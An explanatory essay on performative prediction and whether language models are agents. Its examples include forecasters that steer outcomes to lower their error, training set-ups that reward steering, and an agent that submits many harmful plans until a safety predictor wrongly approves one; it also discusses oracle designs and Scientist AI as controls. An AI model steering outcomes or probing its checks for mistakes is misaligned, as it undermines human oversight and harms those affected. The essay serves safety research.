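Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI program predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. In a simplified version of their example, publishing the forecast *p* makes the true chance of a run

q = 0.1 + 0.8p

A forecast of 0 leaves a 10% chance of a run, and a forecast of 1 produces a 90% chance. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point.

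Suppose the program first publishes a forecast of 0.2. Runs then happen in 26% of cases, so when engineers retrain the program on the outcomes, it forecasts 0.26. Publishing 0.26 raises the true chance to 0.308, which becomes the next forecast after retraining. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5, and after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.47. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces gives the same model again, which happens here when the forecast is 0.5.

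A program could also choose its forecast by calculating the expected squared error, including the effect of publishing:

E = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event itself is. If the forecast has no influence on the event, the program can reduce only the inaccuracy. If the forecast does influence the event, the program can also make the event less uncertain.

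| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast has the highest expected error. A program that minimises this error therefore announces 0 or 1, although each is off by ten percentage points. Perdomo and colleagues call the error-minimising choice performatively optimal.

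From a forecast of 0.2, where the true chance is 0.26, the two procedures move the forecast in opposite directions. Retraining treats the outcomes in its data as given, so it raises the forecast, because a slightly higher forecast has a lower error if the true chance stays at 0.26. If the program also accounts for how the forecast changes the true chance, a slightly lower forecast has a lower error.

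In this example, 0 and 1 are equally good announcements for the program that accounts for its influence. Changing the formula slightly, to q = 0.12 + 0.8p, breaks the tie. Announcing 0 would then give an expected error of 0.12, and announcing 1 would give 0.08. The program would therefore announce that a run is certain, and bring about a run 92% of the time. It would do this because a run is slightly easier to predict, and would need no hostility towards the bank.

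### What a passive predictor lacks

The bank-run example allows an exact definition. Let L(p, q) be the expected loss from forecasting *p* when the true chance is *q*, and let f(p) be the true chance after the program publishes *p*. The two ways of choosing a forecast are

passive: choose the p′ that minimises L(p′, q), with q held fixed

steering: choose the p′ that minimises L(p′, f(p′))

A passive predictor is one whose outputs come from the passive rule, which scores every candidate forecast against the same outcome. No candidate therefore gets credit for making the outcome easier to predict.

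A passive predictor can still affect the world. A predictor has influence if f(p) varies with *p*, as it does for a published forecast but not for one nobody sees. It is sensitive to its influence if changing f would change its forecasts. It has a preference about the result if it chooses forecasts partly for the outcomes they lead to. A passive predictor may have influence and be sensitive to it, but it has no preference about the result.

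| Bank-run forecaster | Influence | Sensitivity | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its forecasts in a drawer | No | No | No |
| Always publishes 0.2 | Yes | No | No |
| Publishes, then learns from the outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishes whatever minimises its error, influence included | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The forecaster that learns from outcomes adapts, but only the one that takes its own influence into account steers. A response to a change in that influence isn't enough to tell them apart. Suppose readers become less nervous, so that q = 0.1 + 0.6p. The retrained forecaster will drift to the new fixed point, 0.25. It has responded to a change in its own influence, but only because the outcomes in its data changed.

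Checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't always show whether a program is steering. The original formula of Oesterheld and colleagues has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so a program could publish only accurate forecasts and still steer by choosing 0.9 over 0.1. Retraining also ends at one of these two numbers, but which one depends on whether it starts below 0.6, which leads to 0.1, or above 0.6, which leads to 0.9.

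Passive predictors can therefore do harm. In the simplified example, retraining moved the forecast from 0.2 towards 0.5 and nearly doubled the chance of a run, although nothing in the procedure favoured runs.

Retraining may also never settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes respond only weakly to changes in the model, and that it can fail to converge without these conditions. For example, if a warning worked so well that the true chance became 1 − p, retraining would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), reports that retraining generative models on their own output similarly converges if the amount of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds related stability results for language models, and notes that repeated training on generated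 text can also make models degenerate.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Changing how a forecaster is scored may not make her accurate if her forecast can influence the event. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who cannot influence the event does best by reporting what she believes. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train language models are both proper. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper rule, there are cases with a single accurate forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is extreme, such as 0 or 1.

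Even weak influence over an outcome distorts forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast chance of heads, the accurate forecast is 0.75. But announcing about 0.83 gives the lowest expected squared error, and makes the true chance about 0.77. The forecaster exaggerates because more confident forecasts make the coin slightly more predictable.

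For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the distortion arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. This requires errors near some probabilities to matter enormously more than errors near others. For example, a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 but a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but for a model of yes-or-no forecasts that includes audits.

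Changing how the forecaster learns is more promising than changing how it is scored. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining leads to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions, because each step treats the outcome as fixed. Prediction markets behave similarly if each trader is too small to move the price much. But *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that an optimum never has a higher expected loss than a stable point. Anyone who compares forecasters only by their results may therefore choose one that steers.

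### Which training methods reward steering

A system can also gain by predicting badly now so that later predictions become easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead systems to do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's own outputs cause in the data it receives. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden when the system could do better by causing it but learns as if it couldn't.

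In their first test, a program had to predict two random numbers at every step. Both averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for each. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number was exactly zero at the next step. The program could therefore make the next step easier by accepting a larger error now. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, almost never led to this behaviour.

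Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to make the bad prediction. Gradient descent did not reward that prediction for making the next problem easier, but the selection step did, because it compared copies by their performance at the end of each interval.

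Their second test was a game that a program played against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the program half a point immediately and earned it one point in the next round. The researchers set the program to count only the current round's reward, so it should never have cooperated. Programs trained without a population, using a simple reinforcement-learning method, almost never cooperated, but programs trained in large populations often did.

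Q-learning, the method behind DQN, failed even without a population. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. This correlation led its estimates to partly credit the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one. Setting a program to ignore the future therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act that way.

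Selection can have the same effect on published forecasts. Suppose the newspaper tries two fixed programs for a year each, one that always announces 0.5 and one that always announces 0. The first is accurate and has an average squared error of about 0.25. The second has an error of about 0.10. If the newspaper keeps the program with the smaller error, it keeps one whose forecasts are off by ten percentage points. Neither program calculated its influence or had a preference, so the steering came from the newspaper's choice.

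To counter this, Krueger and colleagues moved the programs between copies of the environment, so that another program benefited from any sacrifice. Unwanted behaviour fell to nearly its original level in both tests, though with small populations and very frequent selection it still appeared up to 20% of the time. The method did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had changed users' interests faster.

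These experiments used tiny programs and deliberately obvious incentives. They show that changing the training method can turn prediction into steering even when the loss stays the same, but they don't show how often this happens in large systems. In 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market that applied a similar selection step to language-model agents. It didn't test steering, because an agent's answers had no effect on the sums it received later.

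### Forecasts that nobody reads

Researchers call an AI system that only answers questions an oracle. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, which gets a score only when nobody sees its answer. A random process occasionally seals an answer, and the training procedure later scores it by comparing it with what happened. People read the other answers, but the oracle gets no score for those, so it has no incentive to influence the readers.

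Suppose runs happen 30% of the time when the newspaper publishes no forecast. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 0.3, which is correct if nobody reads it. When the newspaper publishes that answer and people read it, the chance of a run rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34, so the forecast is four percentage points too low.

This mismatch is sometimes useful. A collision alarm warns a driver what will happen if she does nothing, and a good alarm makes her brake, so the predicted crash doesn't happen. But a saver who reads a forecast in the newspaper wants to know what will happen now that everyone else has read it too. A forecast that ignores its effect on readers could badly mislead her if forecasts had a stronger effect.

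The oracle also learns only from the sealed answers, so it learns slowly if sealing is rare. Readers may take a missing forecast as a bad sign and change what they do. The newspaper could print a human expert's forecast on those days instead, but the oracle would then be predicting what happens when readers see that forecast.

The oracle also needs a separate score for each answer. If its training rewarded the total score over many questions, it might use one answer to make later questions easier. Even with separate scores, an accurate answer can be dangerous if the oracle predicts text that another AI system will write. For example, an oracle asked to predict next year's most-read article may reproduce persuasive text from a harmful system.

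### Short-sighted predictors

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) builds its approach around a myopic, or short-sighted, predictor, which makes each output the best prediction possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier. Such a predictor wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better, though it might describe an agent doing so if it predicted that one would.

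"Conditioning Predictive Models" compares a predictor to a model of what certain cameras will record. Given some observations, the predictor infers what the world must be like and what the cameras will probably show next. To get research results, for example, a user might supply a record of a scientist starting a project and ask what the record would show a year later. The predictor would have to work out what the scientist did during that year, but it wouldn't need to want the project to succeed.

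*Using predictors in corrigible systems* makes a related distinction between goal-seeking in a model's output and goal-seeking in the model itself. A model that writes convincing dialogue for a blackmailer has produced goal-directed text, but this doesn't show that the model shares the blackmailer's goal, just as a novelist who writes the same scene needn't want the money. An ideal predictor would make no systematic errors in its probabilities, so it could not distort a prediction to serve another goal.

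But a predictor with a short time horizon can still steer outcomes with a single answer. The program that announces 0 or 1 for the bank does this while considering only the error of that one forecast. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* rules out such self-fulfilling prophecies by assumption. A training method that holds outcomes fixed would prevent them, but then the method, not the short horizon, keeps the predictor passive.

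The Q-learning result from Krueger and colleagues raises a further doubt, because the researchers had set that program's horizon to a single round. Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction is simpler than most objectives, so a model should learn it as intended more easily. But they warn that training a model to predict is not enough to make it safe to rely on, since it may behave differently in situations unlike its training.

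A short-sighted predictor can also give dangerous answers. If a user follows a harmful plan from the model, people get hurt whether or not the model aimed for the plan to succeed. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* claims that prediction still has an advantage, because such a result would usually take several mistakes in setting up and questioning the predictor, whereas a system that searches widely for reward may find a harmful plan by default.

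### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a passive predictor is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would generate theories to explain data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could help scientists, check the actions that an AI agent proposes, and assist research on safer AI. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it could predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no effect.

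The 2025 paper used no equations. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave a mathematical account of the predictor. Its target is the probability that a statement is true given a fixed body of evidence:

P(statement | evidence)

The evidence separates facts from claims. If someone writes on a website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the evidence includes the fact that they wrote this, and the predictor must estimate whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues intend this to stop the system from imitating what people say, including when they deceive others or try to preserve themselves.

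Their central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that training must not reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This also rules out choosing among saved versions of a predictor by their errors after deployment, which is how the newspaper came to keep the program that always announced 0. Developers may add later observations to the evidence for a new predictor, but only as ordinary data.

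The predictor can still reason about its own influence. Before the system publishes a forecast *q*, it can check whether

q = Q(run | do(publish q))

Here Q is the predictor's estimate, and "do" marks an intervention. Q therefore reflects the effects of publishing 0.9, but the publication is not used as evidence that the bank was already in trouble. In the simplified bank-run example, only 0.5 passes the test.

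If several numbers pass, as in the version with 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, ordinary software around the predictor chooses among them by written criteria that people can inspect. It might choose 0.1 because publishing that number makes a run less likely. This is steering, but it happens in that software rather than in the trained network. If no number passes, the software can publish the one with the smallest mismatch or give no answer.

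Bengio and colleagues also derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make a specified harm too likely even when a safety check filters its answers:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They define R by grouping possible predictors by training loss and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

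The inequality follows closely from the definitions of C and R, so the harder part is showing that both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because training never rewards the harm. Neither number comes from a measurement of a real system.

One objection is that training could favour dangerous predictors without rewarding harm. Predicting people and companies well requires the ability to plan, and a network with that ability might start using it for plans of its own. If it did so only after deployment, its training loss would not reveal the problem. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still need a precise pattern of errors that nothing in training favours. Training loss would also fail to reveal a network that printed nonsense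 only after deployment, but few people expect training to produce one.

This reply makes it less plausible that a predictor would develop a particular hidden aim, but it doesn't show that planning ability and harmful aims are unrelated in large networks, which is the assumption that keeps C small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could hold knowledge it doesn't express in words, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

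Their guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions among several predictors. They describe what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. The progress between 2025 and 2026 was therefore mainly theoretical. The assumptions are now stated clearly enough for researchers to test, but the 2026 paper does not test them on a trained system.

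### When users act on predictions

A tool AI gives people information or advice and leaves the decisions to them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that market pressure would turn such tools into agents. People take time to read and approve each recommendation, so companies that let a system act directly would outcompete those that don't. A system that chooses its own data and calculations can also learn more efficiently than one that waits for people to supply them.

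A few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent. Suppose the bank's managers have a passive predictor and ten possible announcements to customers. A script uses the predictor to estimate the chance of a run after each announcement, then posts the one with the lowest chance. The predictor's estimates are no less accurate than before, and it still has no preference about the result. But the predictor and the script together act to prevent runs, and would post a different announcement if customers' reactions changed. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent even if the predictor isn't.

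Such a system also acts on the prediction rather than on the result people care about. Hubinger and colleagues describe a planner that always picks the action predicted to lead to the largest number of happy people. If the predictor predicts only what cameras will show, the planner may pick an action that just makes people look happy on camera. The more actions the planner evaluates, the more likely it is to find one that makes people look happy when they aren't.

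Gwern's argument is strong against the idea that building passive predictors will keep agents out of use, but weaker against the idea that a passive predictor is a safer part to build agents from. An engineer can read and change the script's aim because it is written in code, while an agent trained by reward may have learned an aim that nobody wrote down. This advantage shrinks if the script also uses the predictor to choose its aim.

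Using the predictor only to block dangerous actions avoids some of these problems, since the predictor no longer picks the action. But an agent that keeps submitting new plans can still search for the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls. When an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor could estimate the likely consequences and a separate test could check what the patch does. The test adds protection only when it catches harmful patches that the predictor would approve.

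## Whether a language model is a predictor or an agent

A passive predictor combined with a short script can form an agent, as with the script that chooses a bank's announcements. A product such as ChatGPT also has several parts, and people who argue about whether it is an agent are often referring to different parts.

### Four candidates

Suppose a user asks a language model for a scene in which a con man sells a forged painting to a collector. At least four things in this exchange could be the agent:

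- The weights: the trained network itself, which produces the con man's lines and the collector's.
- The character: a figure in the text, such as the con man. He wants the collector's money, and he is gone when the scene ends.
- The assistant: the figure that later training makes the model write by default. It agreed to write the scene, and it will answer the user's next request.
- The model with its tool loop: the weights, the software that carries out commands, and the record of what has happened so far. If the user wants the scene in a file, this combination saves it.

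When a language model uses the same weights to produce a con man and a collector, two characters who want opposite things, the con man's aim can't simply be the aim of the weights.

Some characters last much longer than a scene. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a passage in which the philosopher David Chalmers describes users who believe that a new being has gradually arisen from their conversations. They give it a name, such as "Aura", and say that it has beliefs and projects of its own. Aura's distinctive traits are in the text of those conversations and in any notes the software has stored, while the same weights produce text for everyone else.

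Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that to call something an agent, we must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it again later. When a bare model gives a single reply, they see no clear way to separate a supposed agent from the network, the user's prompt or the situation the text describes. The same prompt may also produce different replies, and a small change in wording may produce a very different one. Adding the conversation history makes the replies more consistent, but the agent's identity then depends on whoever edits that history.

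This is a strong objection to treating Aura as an agent, since a user could delete or rewrite her. It is weaker against the model with its tool loop, which leaves a changed program on a disk and a log of the steps that produced it. People can depend on records too. *Transforming Agency* compares a language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Altering his notes could change what he does next, but he would still be an agent.

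### Simulators and role play

In the Astral Codex Ten essay *Janus' Simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes three designs that early writers on AI safety had in mind. An agent would pursue a goal, such as stopping global warming, without further instructions. A genie would carry out one order and wait for the next, and an oracle would only answer questions. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in the September 2022 essay *Simulators* that models like GPT are none of these.

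On this view, a model that has learned only to predict text is more like the laws of physics than an agent. The same laws govern a falling rock and a person walking home, but the laws themselves have no goal. Similarly, the model can produce a character who pursues a goal and then an accident that ruins his plans, because both are plausible in a story.

Alexander repeats an anecdote that fits this view. A user got a poor answer from a model, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a good one. The model was continuing a text both times, but the second text was about a cleverer speaker.

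In "Role play with large language models" (2023), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues made the related proposal that a chatbot be described as playing a part. They illustrated this with twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object has one in mind before the first question, but a model that says so may not. If the user regenerates the model's final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers.

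Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested a similar game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed them ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. But when the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. Once a sampled choice appeared in the conversation, the models also stuck to it in about 99% of cases.

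These results are evidence against the idea that a hidden speaker decides what to say before the text shows any sign of the decision. They also show that a commitment can be stable once it is in the text. A model that writes private notes before it replies could therefore make a real choice in those notes and keep to it.

The comparison with physics assumes that training rewarded only prediction, which isn't true of current assistants. Alexander explains that if developers punish a model for simulating bad characters, it starts to simulate good ones, until it only ever simulates a helpful assistant. That overstates the change, because the assistant will still write a con man's lines on request. Still, reward training changes the model's weights to make outputs that scored well more likely, whereas the laws of physics don't change to help some people succeed.

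### Conditions that language models may fail

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply the three conditions of the 2009 definition (individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry) to language models.

They argue that a language model fails the first because it neither makes nor maintains itself, and its own activity doesn't affect it. They also find it unclear what the individual would be. It could be the input as it passes through the network, the network that transforms the input, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is calculating.

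It fails the second because it has nothing to lose and its goals come from a loss function that engineers chose. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model can often find its own mistakes when a user asks it to, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This is weaker evidence for a model in a tool loop, which can read that its repair has failed the tests and try another. They would reply that such behaviour is "purpose-structured", meaning it has the form of purposeful work because the model learned from purposeful people. That reply depends on the premise that a norm must come from what a system does to keep itself going, so it applies however many mistakes the model catches.

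A language model only partly fails the third condition. A prompt starts the model, which then moves towards its next output like something rolling downhill. In a tool loop, though, the model can partly escape this by changing the landscape it rolls through. The model with its loop therefore comes closer to meeting the condition than the weights alone, though Barandiaran and Almendros count neither as an agent. They instead call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks.

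They accept that a different theory of mind would make it hard to deny that language models are agents. Some philosophers identify thinking with drawing inferences from representations of the world, such as concluding from a forecast of rain that you need an umbrella. Language models can draw such inferences.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. On their account, three things must shape an agent's actions and goals: what it has learned and done as an individual, the range of things it can do, and its environment. Its actions and goals must also change those three things. An agent must also form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack things open with a stone to get food may start trying to crack open everything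 it finds.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language-model systems of about 2023 fell short of agency. Coscientist, for example, combined GPT-4 with web search and laboratory equipment and could carry out a chemical reaction from a one-line request, but they considered it more a tool than an agent. However, they thought the "generative agents" of Smallville, a simulated town, could count as genuine agents within the simulation. One of these characters, Eddy Lin, starts as a paragraph about a friendly musician, then stores what happens to him and plans his days accordingly. The researchers who built the characters denied that they were genuine agents and reported that the characters sometimes invented events.

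This verdict applies to Eddy Lin, a character with a memory, and not to the weights, which all the residents of Smallville share. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude single-celled organisms because a cell's reactions seem to depend on its kind rather than on what it has learned. *Transforming Agency* reaches nearly the opposite verdict. Barandiaran and Almendros accept the bacterium as an agent and would exclude Eddy Lin. The two accounts disagree about whether an agent needs a life to maintain or a history of its own.

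### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, sets a higher standard because his subject is moral responsibility. He argues that only a system with commitments can be responsible for what it does. To have commitments, a system needs states that mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22 °C in a cold room is faulty, but it isn't mistaken the way a person is when she wrongly thinks she sees a dog in the yard. People give the thermometer's reading its meaning, and Keshet thinks they do the same for a language model's output.

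A model can give different answers to the same prompt because the software draws tokens at random. Keshet is right that this isn't choice, as an experiment by Shkolnikov shows. He gave models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. When the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false. This happened even when the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability, and in those cases the error came from the random draw rather than the model's ranking.

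But the software can also be set to take the most probable token every time. This removes the random draw but leaves open whether the calculation that ranks the tokens responds to reasons. Keshet answers that even models that reason at length before replying only select statistically among sequences. That doesn't settle whether the whole system pursues a goal, just as knowing that a chess program only does arithmetic doesn't settle whether it pursues one.

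His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn from human text without sampling their own outputs. This is true of next-token prediction but not of reward training, which scores outputs the model itself has produced. And even if language models can't be morally responsible, they might still be agents. A cat hunting a mouse is acting, for example, though nobody holds it morally responsible.

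### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, also connect meaning with intention, but they find a reason to take the model's intentions seriously. They first defend the view that a language model is like a photocopier or a printing press, which passes on what people wrote. On this view, even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human text, but new references are harder to explain. Suppose a model in a tool loop finds a fault that appears only after midnight and calls it "the pumpkin bug". Nobody had used that name for the fault before, so its reference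 doesn't seem to come from earlier text. One simple explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to the fault.

Interpretationism, a theory close to Dennett's, makes that explanation easy to accept, because under it a system has beliefs, desires and intentions as long as they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the theory doesn't require consciousness, sentience or intelligence. Lederman and Simon Goldstein have since used it to ask what ChatGPT wants.

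An interpretationist has to compare several hypotheses about a chatbot. "It wants to produce likely text" is hard to use, because an observer would need to know which text is likely. "It wants to help the user within certain rules" predicts that it will answer in the user's language, ask about missing details and refuse some requests. "It plays whatever part suits the prompt" predicts the same behavior for ordinary prompts, and also predicts that the chatbot will play a con man when the prompt calls for one.

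Ordinary conversations can't separate the last two hypotheses. An observer would have to try prompts that cast the model in a different role, such as a saboteur. The role-play hypothesis explains more if the model drops its usual aims as soon as its role changes, while attributing those aims to the assistant explains more if they persist across many different roles. The answer could differ between models, and it would be weak evidence about whether the weights alone have aims.

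In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look at internal representations as well as dispositions to act. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle think it is a mistake to look for agency inside a model, because agency is a status that people give one another in social situations. They would ask when people start to treat an AI system as an agent, and they warn that companies may encourage this to shift blame from themselves to the system. The warning is reasonable, and the users who believe in Aura show that such attributions vary. But an engineer also needs to know whether a system will change its commands when their effects change, and how people regard the system doesn't determine that.

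### What reward training changes

The effect of reward is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose that a common programming fault has two popular repairs. In the training text, 70% of programmers used repair A and 30% used repair B, but only B works. Let *q* be the probability that the model writes B. If it learns from the text alone, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 · log₂(1 − q) − 0.3 · log₂ q

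which is lowest at *q* = 0.3. The model then makes the programmers' mistake as often as they did. If it instead gets a reward of 1 when the program's tests pass and 0 when they fail, its expected reward is

J(q) = q

which is highest at *q* = 1, so training pushes the model towards the repair that works.

Now suppose that the computer changes so that only A works. The old text doesn't change, so L is still lowest at *q* = 0.3. But the expected reward becomes 1 − *q*, so further training on reward moves *q* towards 0. This applies the test from *Discovering Agents* to the training process. With reward, what the model learns to write depends on the effects of its outputs. This weakens the premise behind the simulator view, at least for the assistant and for models that developers trained in tool loops.

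*Transforming Agency* describes later training methods in which a second model scores each step of a solution. This second model has learned from steps that people marked as right or wrong, so the reward depends partly on what looks like good reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a reward-trained model write about 800,000 worked examples, then trained smaller models to match them. The smaller models were therefore imitating behaviour that came from reward.

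Butlin's account would probably separate the teacher from the students, as it separated DQN from its copy. The teacher might be an agent and the students not, even if their answers are similar. Whether the teacher is an agent also depends on what counts as one action. If a whole answer is a single action followed at once by a score, the teacher resembles a program that chooses between slot machines, which Butlin does not count as an agent. If every token is an action, early tokens can be valuable for what they make possible later, and the teacher may be an agent. Training in a tool loop largely removes this doubt, because each command changes what the model observes next.

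### Learning by acting

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats prediction and action as parts of one process. A system can reduce the gap between what it expects and what it senses by changing its expectations or by changing the world. For example, a person who expects to be warm but feels cold can put on a coat.

Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argued in 2024 that generative AI is passive by this standard, because it learns without acting. An animal learns what things mean by interacting with them, while a language model only receives text about them. In 2023, Jan Kulveit and two colleagues had instead described language models as unusual active-inference agents, whose outputs affect what they later "sense", but very slowly. People publish text that a model wrote, and some of it ends up in later models' training data.

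This slow loop lets language models influence their future data. Ordinary retraining on that data wouldn't make them steer, just as it didn't make the bank-run forecaster steer. But selecting versions by their loss on text they had helped to shape could make them steer. The loop runs through a series of models, so the agent, if there is one, would be the whole series and not the assistant in a single conversation.

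Training a model with reward while it uses tools gives it much faster feedback on its actions, since a failed command can lower its reward within minutes. The model therefore learns partly by acting, which weakens Pezzulo's premise. Someone could still object that files and web pages are a poor substitute for a physical world, but that is a separate objection from the claim that the model is passive.

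The table lists the candidate that each account mainly judges.

| Account | Candidate | Verdict | Deciding premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| janus | The weights | Not an agent, but can produce characters that act like one | Training rewards only prediction |
| *Transforming Agency* | The weights, alone and with tools | Not an agent, though tools help with one condition | Norms must come from self-maintenance |
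| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | A model or character with its own memory | Not yet, except perhaps inside a simulation | An agent needs its own history and new goals |
| Keshet | The weights and the sampling | Not a responsible agent | Outputs must mean something to the system |
| Interpretationism | Usually the assistant | An agent if beliefs and desires explain its behaviour well | Nothing more than good explanation is needed |
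| Kulveit and colleagues | A series of models and the text they produce | An unusual agent | A slow loop through training data is enough |

Janus and an interpretationist could therefore both be right, because the weights may have no aims while the assistant they produce has some.

### Beliefs and plans inside the network

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that work like beliefs. They asked two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, questions that came with a false suggestion. For example, a prompt might claim that Fiat made a car that was actually made by Nissan, then ask who made it.

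As the model reasoned, the researchers copied its activations into a second run of the same model, putting them in place of the "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the second run mentioned Nissan or Fiat. They measured the strength of a belief as the share of tested places in the network whose activations produced the matching word. If 60% of the places produced Nissan and 20% produced Fiat, the difference would be 0.4 in favour of Nissan, the true answer. The table gives the median difference for factual questions.

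| What the prompt added | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer as a claim from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer as a claim from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The neutral sentence had a much smaller effect than the claims, so the measure doesn't just reflect which words the prompt contains. To test for cause and effect, the researchers strengthened the belief that the model had not acted on and measured the relative scores of the two answers. The scores moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the belief, compared with 50% expected by chance. These figures count any movement in that direction, even if the answer stayed the same.

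They also tested whether models can monitor these states. After seeing 30 labelled examples, a model had to say whether a belief was weak, medium or strong. On factual questions the two models were right 42% to 54% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a harder task about what a pronoun refers to, Llama barely beat chance.

The study provides evidence that something like a belief helps to cause the output, but no evidence of a desire, which Davidson also requires. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues assume that language models are agents and count the final answer as the action, so the study doesn't test whether the models are agents. A weather-forecasting model could pass a similar test if strengthening its internal representation of low pressure made it predict rain.

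Evidence of planning has similar limits. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This counts against the idea that a model's processing concerns only the next token, and it weakens a remark in *Transforming Agency* that language models have great difficulty taking future tokens into account. But working out the rhyme early would also help a pure predictor of rhyming verse. The study found a plan for how the line would end, but no sign of a plan to affect a reader.

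### Whose objective it is

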